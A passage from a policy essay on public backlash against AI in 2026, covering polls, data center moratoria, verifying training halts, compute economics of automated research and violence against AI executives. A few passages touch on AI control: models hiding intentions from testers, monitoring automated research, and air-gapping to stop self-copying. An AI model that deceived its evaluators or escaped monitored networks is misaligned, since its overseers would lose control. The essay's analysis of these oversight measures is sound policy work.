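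This is only partly reassuring for established democracies, because oil states still need people to run their ministries and security forces, and AI might eventually do that work too. Drago and Laine also think better surveillance would make it easier for autocrats to ignore the threat of revolt, which helped persuade some Gulf monarchies to build welfare states.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A large backlash could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, since they expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion, which would weaken resistance as the need for it grows.

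The public's economic leverage would probably matter most in a slow takeoff. In a software-driven takeoff, a few companies could automate AI research before most people had lost their jobs. The public would still have its leverage but little time to use it, given how slowly legislatures work.

### Whether harm would enlarge the opposition instead

Job losses might make opponents of AI more numerous and more determined. People who lose work know it and have a strong reason to organize, while everyone else gains only a little from cheaper services. But AI companies are few, rich and well organized, so the outcome would depend on which side had more influence over officials.

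Polls in late 2026 suggest that using AI doesn't make people support it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October survey in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, although 50% called it good for them personally. Adults under 30, who are probably among the heaviest users, were the most negative. In the same survey, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. People who worry about losing that ability may see dependence on AI as a reason to resist it.

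UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports a CNBC poll from the same month in which 52% of registered voters wanted to pause advanced AI development until Congress adopted safety rules. Another 32% wanted to continue so that the United States would not fall behind China. Data center construction had grown over the year despite the local moratoria and ballot measures.

So resistance and economic use can grow together, which counts against the claim that people will defend whatever they use. But this doesn't show what would happen once people relied on AI much more heavily. In 2026 most voters would have lost little from a pause on new models, and governments were still funded largely by people's taxes. None of these polls measured whether people would give up a service they needed.

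Both arguments could be right. Job losses could lead millions of people to oppose AI while leaving each with less power, since a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work. Votes would remain effective for longer, provided elected officials still controlled the government. The public's best chance to act might therefore come after many people have seen the harm but while employers still need them.

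### Stopping new training while keeping existing systems

If a country bans training more capable models but lets people keep using existing ones, its inspectors first have to find the large clusters of chips and then tell training from inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that simple measurements such as power use may be enough to separate the two. Inspectors can also check how many chips are working on one task, because large training runs occupy thousands of them for many days. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this test as weak between states, since a government that controls the chips can divide a large job into small, innocent-looking ones. The test should work better against a company that rents its chips.

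Data center operators could report what their chips were doing, and inspectors could check the reports by rerunning a random sample of the computations. If a fraction p of the reports is false, a random sample of k reports has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of including at least one false report. If 1% are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of catching one, however many reports there are. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), checks of this kind would need only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors.

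Checks that rely on an operator's reports would not reveal work the operator left out of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a digital fingerprint of all the traffic entering and leaving a data center. The device would not directly prevent secret computing inside the data center, but it would make the results harder to get out.

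Small experiments are harder to control. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of those innovations with less computing power than 8 H100s provide. The draft treaty would allow unmonitored clusters twice that size, so the hardware rules alone would leave much of this research untouched. Researchers would still need large clusters to confirm that their ideas worked at scale, and inspectors there could look for unfamiliar methods. Scher guesses that illegality and stigma would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

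The country would also have to control what people did with existing systems, because a model good enough at programming could help them design its successor. The government could scan everyone's requests for signs of AI research, or let chips run only approved models. But users could disguise their requests, and testers currently cannot reliably prove that a model lacks an ability. Scanning would also be intrusive, and Scher warns that governments could use such measures for political repression, so a public that had demanded a halt might not accept them.

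OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a small trial of stopping only AI training, which the company could not do even with full access to its own machines. The technology site tbreak reported that the August pause covered training and that OpenAI kept serving customers. But after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the September pause included internal use of the company's most advanced models, which resumed on October 1. OpenAI was trying to prevent security breaches, not to halt progress, but internal use of its models also speeds up research.

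Inspectors would have no such access abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before developers in some other country caught up. A country that paused would also have to protect the weights of its existing models, since a thief could improve them somewhere without restrictions.

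The earlier the country began, the less of this control it would need. While people still did most AI research, inspectors could focus on large clusters and leading researchers and leave ordinary users largely alone. Once AI could do the research, someone with a hidden cluster and a copy of the right model could continue it. In the summer of 2026, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and nobody had established how much higher that share could go before a halt on training would also require controlling everyday use.

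## Whether the resistance targets what drives a takeoff

Opponents of data centers won most of their victories in 2026 against projects that companies had not started building. A software-driven takeoff would run on chips that companies had already installed. Whether this opposition can slow such a takeoff depends on how companies respond when a town rejects a data center and, above all, on how much AI research relies on new chips.

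### What a moratorium stops

Most moratoria stop officials from reviewing or approving new applications. Data centers that are already running can keep operating, and those that already have permits can usually go ahead.

Aurora, a large suburb of Denver, adopted a typical data center moratorium on November 23, 2026. OutFront Magazine (2026) reports that the city will not review new data center applications for much of its area until September 30, 2027, or until it adopts detailed rules for the industry, whichever comes first.

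The loss of computing power comes later. A developer who has not yet applied still needs approval, a power connection, a building and the chips to fill it, which Chan and colleagues estimate takes years. A campus that Aurora declined to consider in late 2026 would probably not have opened before 2028. Developers had also broken ground on 38 gigawatts of capacity elsewhere in the country over the previous year, and town councils that act now will not stop those projects from opening. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, AI could be running year-long research projects by the summer of 2028, about when blocking new campuses would start to reduce the supply of computing power.

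Some local measures can block projects that already have zoning approval. In April 2026 the utility authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, approved a twelve-month halt on new water and sewage connections for data centers, on top of a zoning moratorium in the city. Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure's Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance* warns developers that water boards, sewer boards and utility commissions can each veto a project that planners have approved. But refusing a connection affects only data centers that have not opened.

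Many data center projects are late for several reasons at once. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026), which the publisher says it wrote partly with GPT-5, cites a February estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 might be late. Even the largest AI companies would notice delays on that scale. But the estimate also covers delays from power shortages and permit problems, so opponents may account for only a small part of it.

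### Ways round a local ban

Aurora's moratorium covers land west and south of a highway junction and leaves undeveloped land to the east open to data centers. According to city documents, the boundary is a buffer for residential areas. This is a sensible way to protect homes, but it does almost nothing to limit computing power because a developer can build a few miles away.

Ten other Colorado cities and counties paused data centers in 2026, each on its own terms. One Aurora resident complained that working "city by city, plot of land by plot of land" was failing. Data Center Frontier expects developers to favour places with supportive politicians, spare electricity and clear rules. Moving still delays them, since few places can supply a very large campus. In San Marcos, Texas, the council voted 5 to 2 to block a $1.5 billion campus that could have drawn two and a half times the city's peak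 electrical load. As more places refuse data centers, finding the next site takes longer. But a count of cancelled projects alone doesn't measure how much of the lost capacity developers build elsewhere.

Developers can also apply before a moratorium begins. Hours before Aurora's took effect, Microsoft filed an application for a data center of about 385,000 square feet. The company had plenty of warning, since the council had rejected a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite pause in October. Public debate about a future ban gives companies with unfinished plans a reason to hurry. On the evening of the vote, residents also learned that Vantage Data Centers had abandoned a 500-megawatt project in the city after months of protest. The protest stopped that project before the moratorium could, and the moratorium came too late to stop Microsoft from applying.

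Generating power on site can get around a grid shortage and answers some of the anger about household bills, but data centers still need land. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, officials refused to rezone land that Talen Energy wanted for data centers near a nuclear power station. Data Center Frontier concludes that putting data centers beside power plants may attract more scrutiny, because residents worry about both.

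Companies can avoid American councils by building abroad. In 2025, American and Emirati partners announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The deal came before the worst of the backlash and had other motives, such as cheap energy and Gulf investment, but it gives companies an alternative to American sites. Their main obstacle there is the US federal government, which decides whether they may export their best chips.

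The easiest way for an AI company to get around a moratorium on new data centers is to shift chips it already has from serving customers to research. It can free up those chips by raising prices or tightening usage limits.

Chan and colleagues estimate how much research those customer-serving chips could support. OpenAI alone has enough of them to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). In a test on AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as top human researchers and cost no more to run than today's. No such systems exist yet, but if they did, a tenth of OpenAI's customer-serving chips could run about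 2 million of them.

A company can cancel out a large delay by shifting chips to research. Suppose it planned to use a quarter of its chips for research, and opposition leaves it with half the chips it planned to have. If it raises the research share to half, its researchers get as many chips as planned, while its customers get only a third of the planned capacity. Users of AI services lose most in that case, and outsiders might not notice that research had continued at full speed. The company can't do this indefinitely, because it loses revenue it needs to buy more chips.

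### What a slower build-out would buy

An example with round numbers shows how much depends on the link between chips and research. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Now suppose that data center delays halve the first factor to 2.5, a much stronger effect than opponents achieved in 2026.

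Because the factors multiply, the speed of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly factor. If that factor drops from F to G, progress that took 12 months would take 12 × ln F ÷ ln G months. With F = 15 and G = 7.5, that is about 16 months.

| Assumption | Yearly factor without delays | Yearly factor with delays | Time for twelve months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays slow only the growth of computing power | 5 × 3 = 15 | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 | About 16 months |
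| Automated research speeds up algorithms to 30-fold | 5 × 30 = 150 | 2.5 × 30 = 75 | About 14 months |
| Research is short of chips, so both factors halve | 5 × 3 = 15 | 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 | About 25 months |

The middle row is closest to a software-driven takeoff. It makes the delay look larger than it is, because a year of progress there is much more than a year of progress today. An advance that takes twelve months at today's rate would take six and a half months with automated research, and seven and a half if the delays also applied. In that scenario, a campaign that halved the growth of computing power would delay each year's worth of today's progress by about a month.

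The bottom row makes a severe assumption, because cutting a threefold factor to 1.5 slows algorithmic progress by almost two-thirds. Researchers would have to be very short of chips for that to happen. If automation and a shortage arrived together, so that algorithms improved 15-fold a year instead of 30-fold, twelve months of progress would take about 17 months.

Reasonable changes to the starting numbers matter less. Chan and colleagues use a 4.5-month doubling time for algorithms, or about sixfold growth a year. Using that instead of the threefold factor shortens the first answer from 16 months to 15. The lower growth in computing power that Genewein and colleagues found, about 3.75-fold a year, lengthens it to 17.

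### Whether AI research needs more chips

Some of the best-known estimates of a software-driven takeoff are based on the assumption that no new chips arrive. In one, published in 2025 by Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Because the stock of chips is held fixed in those estimates, a moratorium that began on the day of full automation would not change them. It would help only if it had already left companies with fewer chips by then.

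Chips affect research in two ways. AI researchers run on them, and so do the experiments that those researchers design.

The growth formula in Chan and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the first effect. Its constant c equals k^λ, where k is the number of AI researchers a company can run at a given level of software quality, and λ is the same measure of returns to extra researchers as before. Halving the chips that run AI researchers halves k. With λ at 1.40, the growth rate falls to 38% of what it would have been, so progress takes about 45 months to become ten times as fast, instead of seventeen. Even a takeoff that needs no new hardware could therefore be much slower if it started with less.

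That result is probably exaggerated. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, although in practice people duplicate one another's work. A lower λ would weaken both the effect of losing chips and the takeoff itself. And a company that lost half its planned chips would cut its AI researchers last.

Economists have mostly argued about whether plentiful AI labour could make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, by choosing experiments better or learning more from each one. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this in 2025 with data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, labour and computing power can replace each other. In another, which accounts for researchers having to test ideas on models near the size of the largest ones, neither can do much without the other.

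Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Better algorithms alone would not solve the problem, because they reduce the compute a given experiment needs but also raise the effective size of the model that the next experiment must imitate. The number of useful experiments per chip therefore stays the same.

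A standard economic formula illustrates how a moratorium could affect research output. Research output is R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The higher ρ is, the more easily labour replaces chips. The two values of ρ below are chosen for contrast and are not estimates.

| How well labour replaces chips | Output with 100 times the labour | Output lost by halving chips today | Output lost by halving chips once labour is 100 times as plentiful |
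|---|---|---|---|
| Well (ρ = 0.5) | 30-fold | 27% | 5% |
| Poorly (ρ = −0.4) | 4-fold | 31% | 46% |

Today, halving the chips available for experiments would slow research by about the same amount whether labour is a good or poor substitute for chips. After automation, if labour is a good substitute, a chip shortage caused by the moratorium would hardly matter just as a takeoff begins. If labour is a poor substitute, the shortage would matter more than it does today, but the takeoff would have been mild even without the moratorium, because even unlimited labour could raise output less than sixfold.

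Evidence on whether AI research needs large experiments is mixed. Barnett found that small clusters were enough for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, which suggests that a good deal of research can continue with very little compute. But the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives large gains in big training runs and relatively small ones in small runs, so a company that could run only small tests might have passed it over. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve such predictions.

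Several papers from the summer of 2026 advanced the argument, though none settled it. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and three co-authors found in July that fast enough automation could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. However, their analysis covers hardware research as well as software, and hardware progress depends on factories and construction sites that public opposition can target. Another July paper, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, examined whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growth in human labour or training compute. It concluded that the productivity gains from AI were still too small for this, but that newer systems were probably approaching the necessary level.

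Philip Trammell examined how far research can be split among many workers. The usual models fit industries that grow by a few percent a year, but they may fail when a company has millions of AI researchers, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence. This constraint would slow a takeoff whether or not towns blocked data centers.

AI companies have much of the evidence that could resolve this. To estimate the returns to research effort, outsiders would need to know how each company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. The standardized reports that Chan and colleagues recommend could include these figures. Campaigners could also use them to see whether opposing data centers slows frontier research or mostly inconveniences the companies' customers.

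Chips probably limit AI research to some extent for now, because people still do much of the work and companies have been willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. But much of that spending is for serving customers, and nobody knows how the limit will change as AI takes over the research.

### What opponents ask for

Data Center Frontier, a trade publication, observes that residents talk about electricity bills, water, taxes and noise even when broader worries about AI or corporate power lie behind their opposition. It tells developers that they can manage the backlash with better sites, clearer plans for power and water, and more benefits for the area. If the worries about AI are real, following this advice could resolve the local complaints without addressing those worries.

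Politicians are already responding to the stated concerns. A New Jersey bill would make data centers that draw 100 megawatts or more commit for at least ten years to taking at least 85% of the electricity service they request, so that households don't pay for power lines a company later abandons. In late 2025 two members of Congress introduced legislation to keep the costs of AI data centers out of household bills. The White House has pressed technology companies to make a voluntary promise to cover the extra costs.

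| Public demand | A measure that would meet it | Likely effect on frontier research |
|---|---|---|
| Lower electricity bills | Data centers pay for their own grid upgrades | Somewhat higher costs |
| Less water use | Recycled cooling water | Almost none |
| Fairer taxes | Fewer tax breaks | Somewhat higher costs |
| Protection from job losses | Limits on replacing workers with AI | Less revenue from AI products |
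| Control over powerful AI | Audits, testing before internal use, limits on training | Could delay or stop a dangerous system |

Only the last row deals directly with what would drive a software-driven takeoff. Chan and colleagues suggest several such measures for governments to consider. Independent evaluators could test AI systems before a company uses them for its own research. Governments could require a company to show that it adequately monitors its automated research before continuing, or to limit how much its systems' abilities increase in a given period. They could also restrict some work to networks cut off from the internet, so that a system could not copy itself elsewhere. These measures would apply to existing data centers as well as planned ones, but few residents at a zoning hearing have reason to know that such options exist.

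Data centers could still connect the two agendas. Chan and colleagues want more oversight of data centers used for automated AI research, and want procedures for responding to incidents to be agreed with their operators. A town council would struggle to set such terms, but a state legislature has wider powers. New Jersey's bill sets a 100-megawatt threshold to protect household bills, but the threshold would also cover many of the sites large enough for frontier training. A state that already requires such sites to report their power use could ask them to report the kind of work they do, though companies would probably challenge the rule in court.

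Anger about jobs might be easier to redirect towards frontier research, since that research produces the systems that replace workers. Unions have members in many countries and long experience of bargaining with governments, so a labour movement could press for an international ban on the research in a way that a residents' group cannot. But workers usually want to keep their jobs and incomes. A government could meet that demand by limiting dismissals or making generous payments, while companies could go on building more capable systems.

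### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

In late March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that combines complaints about data centers with worries about AI. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed a law on their power use, environmental impact and social risks. According to Data Center Frontier, the bill's stated reasons include higher electricity bills, pollution from new power plants, and fears about the social and economic consequences of the unrestrained spread of AI.

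That description brings AI risk into the bill without defining it. "Social risks" could include losing control of an advanced system, or only harms such as unemployment and fake videos. A law that dealt only with unemployment and fake videos might be enough to end the moratorium, so the moratorium's value for safety would depend on what Congress wrote later.

A national halt would close several of the gaps in local ones. Developers could not move to the next county or state, and applying early would not protect a project if the law stopped construction itself. But companies could still shift their existing chips from customers to research, or build abroad. If computing power limits research, a national halt might slow frontier AI research far more than any number of town moratoria. Otherwise, its main effect would be more expensive AI services.

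The bill might also work as a bargaining tool. Companies that could not build would have a strong reason to accept federal rules quickly, perhaps including audits they would otherwise resist, but an equally strong reason to push for a weak law that ended the halt. Even the bill's supporters acknowledge that it has little chance of becoming law in the current Congress, and Data Center Frontier expects its influence to come from making state and local restrictions seem more moderate.

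### Whether badly aimed pressure still helps

Some people who worry about advanced AI complain that much public criticism of it is badly targeted. They say campaigners focus on the water a data center uses while companies automate their research out of public view. A movement that wins on water may then stop campaigning.

The usual reply is that untargeted resistance slows risky work along with everything else. Frontier companies need enormous amounts of money and computing power, so anything that makes data centers slower to build or more expensive sets back their plans somewhat. Campaigners also have far more influence over a building permit than over a training run. Pressure from a broad movement may persuade officials to consider better-targeted rules that nobody would have proposed otherwise.

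The reply is strongest if chips limit research. Friction would add four months to each year of progress under the assumptions in the first row of the illustration, and more than a year under those in the third. But the measured effect on construction in 2026 was small, and a chip shortage can also hold back safety research.

Delaying new data centers also makes existing ones more valuable, which campaigners may not intend. This favours companies that already own many chips over rivals that would have to build. If fewer companies remained at the frontier, they might find it easier to agree on a slowdown. But they would also have more influence over officials, and worried employees or customers would have fewer competitors to turn to.

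## How backlash could produce disorderly bans, crackdowns and violence

Public pressure after an accident can also lead officials to overreact, adopting a rule that costs more or lasts longer than the evidence justifies. A strict rule is not necessarily an overreaction. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the plane for twenty months, until November 2020. The ban was severe, but it covered only the model with the known fault, whereas grounding every Boeing jet would have been an overreaction. Regulators lifted the ban once they had approved new software and pilot training.

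The political scientist Moshe Maor defines policy overreaction as policy whose costs exceed its benefits, counting perceived costs and benefits as well as measured ones. Thomas Birkland's research on "focusing events" helps explain when overreaction is likely. These are sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Voters then demand a response before anyone has studied the problem, and groups can offer proposals they already had. Such an event is good evidence that something is wrong, but it gives little information about how strong a remedy should be or how long it should last.

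### Temporary halts that become permanent

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government suspended the country's oldest nuclear reactors for three months. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023. Opponents of a long AI pause cite this case. One of them, writing in 2023, put the chance of an indefinite halt at between 10% and 50%, defining it as legal limits that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end.

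Governments could stop advanced AI by banning it outright, as many countries have banned human cloning, by extending a halt that was meant to be temporary, or by tightening the rules until nobody can comply. American companies may legally build nuclear plants, for example, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

If governments temporarily halted AI development, the most likely outcome might be that they extend the halt. To end it, officials would need some assurance that the next system is safe, but a central worry about advanced AI is that it could hide its intentions from its testers. If the law required proof of safety, researchers might need decades to provide it. People who wanted the halt for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, would also fight to keep it.

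In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds a psychological reason for continued delay. Officials could postpone each launch date, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not yet." Delay could also continue if the officials are always healthy people with decades to live, because each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

The historical record is mixed. Biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and had resumed most of them under new guidelines by 1976. In 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017. The nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on test explosions collapsed in 1961, two years before a treaty banned tests above ground. The German case also had special causes. An earlier government had legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002,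 and Angela Merkel's government had delayed it only months before Fukushima, so many people already wanted permanent closure.

Companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars would press hard to end an AI halt. Three years after the 10% to 50% estimate, the US government still had no binding safety rule for frontier training, so the upper end looks too high for the near future, though a catastrophe could change that quickly.

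A permanent halt would also become harder to enforce. If an international ban made computing ten times as expensive, but the price kept halving every two to three years, as it has since 1945, computing would return to its old price within seven to ten years. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller machines and more of what ordinary researchers write to one another. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, finds the surveillance needed to police research on algorithms much scarier than controls on chips.

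### The jump when a halt ends

Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years, but companies keep buying chips for their customers and researchers keep improving algorithms in small experiments. When the ban ends, a company can use its accumulated chips and better algorithms in a single run. The growth factors from Genewein and colleagues give a rough idea of how much could build up during the ban.

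| What continues during a two-year ban on large training runs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Possible jump at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chip spending and algorithms both improve as before | 11-fold | About 127-fold |
| Algorithms improve, chip spending stays flat | 4.5-fold | About 20-fold |
| Chip spending grows, algorithms stand still | 3.75-fold | About 14-fold |
| Chips only get cheaper | 1.5-fold | About 2-fold |

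In the first row, companies end up no further ahead than they would have been without the ban, because two years of uninterrupted growth would also have brought a 127-fold increase. But they make the whole increase in one step, skipping the intermediate models in which researchers would have found new faults and leaving society no time to adapt to weaker systems first. The figures are upper estimates, because during a ban researchers lose the large runs they learn a good deal from, and companies have less reason to buy chips they can't use for training.

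Officials could release the overhang gradually. If they let training runs grow only at the old pace, the gap would never close, because chips and algorithms keep improving too. If they let training runs double twice as often as before, the gap left by a two-year ban would take two more years to close, and impatient companies would be lobbying throughout. Officials might also find the jump so alarming that they never end the ban, so overhang is another reason a temporary halt could become permanent.

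The data center moratoria of 2026 carry little of this risk because they delay buildings, and a company has little reason to stockpile chips it can't power. A ban on training alone would target frontier development more directly, but it would leave a much larger overhang.

### Research that moves out of sight

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program, partly under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Russia acknowledged the program only in 1992. Because the treaty had no inspections, one of the least open countries could continue its program while law-abiding countries stopped theirs.

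Better algorithms would help a hidden AI project catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer stopped completely, a rival with a tenth of its computing power could match it in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Both figures assume the rival alone could sustain the whole field's earlier rate of progress. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, but automated research might speed it up.

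Research could also move out of public view legally. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push work from civilian companies into military programs. Those programs would probably focus more on destructive uses, face less democratic oversight, and perhaps do alignment work less competently. A hurried legislature might well accept such an exemption as an easy way to win votes from members who worry about rival countries.

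A secret project is harder to run because it can't recruit openly or buy chips from ordinary suppliers. Governments already ban some kinds of weapons research, and Carlsmith thinks that seriously enforcing such a ban at home usually deters most people. He is less hopeful about verifying what a rival government does, but he guesses that a large coalition of countries focusing on chips could be fairly confident for at least a few years that nobody was building world-ending systems.

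### Control in fewer hands

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power over AI, but he largely exempts ordinary domestic regulation from this concern. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could likewise examine a company's evidence that its next system was safe, and keep the company's secrets, without ever controlling a model itself.

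This separation is much harder to maintain between rival countries. An international body that approved new American systems would need to know how they worked. If some of the body's staff might be working for China, the United States would expect its secrets to leak, perhaps into a covert program. Governments could avoid the problem by pooling their research in one joint project. Or one country could become dominant enough, perhaps by using AI in its military, to impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, a few people would control the most capable systems.

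An emergency could also weaken the separation at home, though Carlsmith does not discuss emergency powers. In June 2026, export controls on Anthropic's models briefly let officials decide which American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5. In a longer emergency, a government could reward its allies with the best systems and deny them to its opponents. Bostrom thinks a government-imposed moratorium would increase the risk that leaders use AI to seize power illegally.

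Leaving development alone carries a similar danger, because a single company or government could gain overwhelming power by winning the race. Carlsmith accepts that a slowdown might reduce this danger by giving countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and setting expiry dates for their powers. He doesn't conclude whether a slowdown would concentrate power more or less overall.

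### Campaigns that create their own opposition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits, and five of them don't require a pause.

| Cause | Possible harms |
|---|---|
| The campaign itself | Rules that add paperwork without reducing risk; discredited warnings if no catastrophe follows; fiercer competition between countries; extremism and polarization; companies and officials who close ranks against safety researchers |
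| A mistimed or incomplete pause | Less support for a later pause; work that moves underground or abroad; a shift to military research; cheating and accusations between countries; overhang |
| A pause that holds | Recession and conflict over scarce resources; longer exposure to existing dangers; a powerful control apparatus; a ban that never ends |

Bostrom gives no probabilities, and some of these harms couldn't happen together, since governments can't both ignore a campaign and ban AI forever. He also says a failed campaign might have benefits, such as leading governments to fund safety research as a milder alternative or to start preparing for AGI sooner.

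Recent evidence is mixed on whether a failed attempt to slow AI makes the next one harder. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. No major company paused and no catastrophe followed, which gave critics an easy argument against such calls. But by September 2026 the head of Anthropic was calling for a slowdown, and California's governor, who vetoed a demanding AI safety bill in 2024, signed a narrower one the next year. The letter and the vetoed bill both failed before they imposed any costs. A halt that had put people out of work for no visible benefit would probably leave more resentment.

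Opposition to a campaign can also turn into lasting conflict. *Why do we need social singularity?*, the August 2026 paper that criticizes gradual disempowerment scenarios for treating people as onlookers, describes a hypothetical split between people whose jobs and investments depend on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Each group defines itself against the other.

False beliefs can drive such a conflict too. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough depositors withdraw their money, and workers may blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused. The paper uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that comes from expecting superhuman AI, possibly before such AI exists. This could plausibly lead to overreaction, because laws would respond to what people expect as well as to what has happened.

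The paper's criticism applies less well to fast-takeoff scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which includes protests, a leak and public fury. An active public also doesn't make a safe outcome more likely by itself. The paper cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament responded by sending troops and making machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use.

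### The violence of 2026

Prosecutors allege that on April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set fire to an outside gate. They say he went to the company's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that, according to officials, he warned in his writings of "impending extinction" and threatened executives at other AI companies.

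He pleaded not guilty in May to charges including attempted murder and attempted arson. AP (2026) reports that his public defender blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. The judge agreed to a mental health evaluation. In July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show enough evidence to justify a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*, 2026).

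Two other incidents that spring involved guns. Within 48 hours of the first attack, police arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says they reportedly had no connection to the first suspect. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots at the home of a city councilor who had supported a $500 million data center. *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* (2026) reports that a note under the doormat read "no data centers". The Texan's alleged motive was fear of human extinction, and the Indianapolis note suggests opposition to a local building project, so both strands of the backlash have involved violence.

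Safety groups immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

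Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman Makes* (2026) quotes him calling fear of AI justified and welcoming good-faith criticism. But he also mentioned a recent "incendiary article" about him and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words. Violence can hurt peaceful critics in this way, by shifting debate from what companies do to how their opponents talk. Many people online reacted very differently, and some joked about the attack or asked where to donate to the bail fund, though such comments are a poor sample of public opinion.

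It is hard to tell whether the violence changed anyone's mind. Pew surveyed people before and after it, in January and August 2026, and opinion of data centers worsened on every question. Any sympathy the violence created for the industry did not reverse the trend, but rising electricity bills and new construction could have hidden a smaller effect. The clearest official response was prosecution, and a federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism. The main AI safety bills that summer came around the time of the Hugging Face break-in in July, not in the weeks after the attack.

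Older research suggests violence usually reduces support for a movement. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s increased sympathy for the movement, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. His evidence is about crowds, and the public may find it easier to separate a lone attacker from a cause.

### Whether a broader movement would be calmer

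Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a movement that could turn their fear into political action. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 survey, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI. The article recommends starting with worries people already have, such as jobs, surveillance and data centers, and allying with those who feel them most. It also notes that decades of climate activism, some of it in existential terms, have not led to the violence one might expect.

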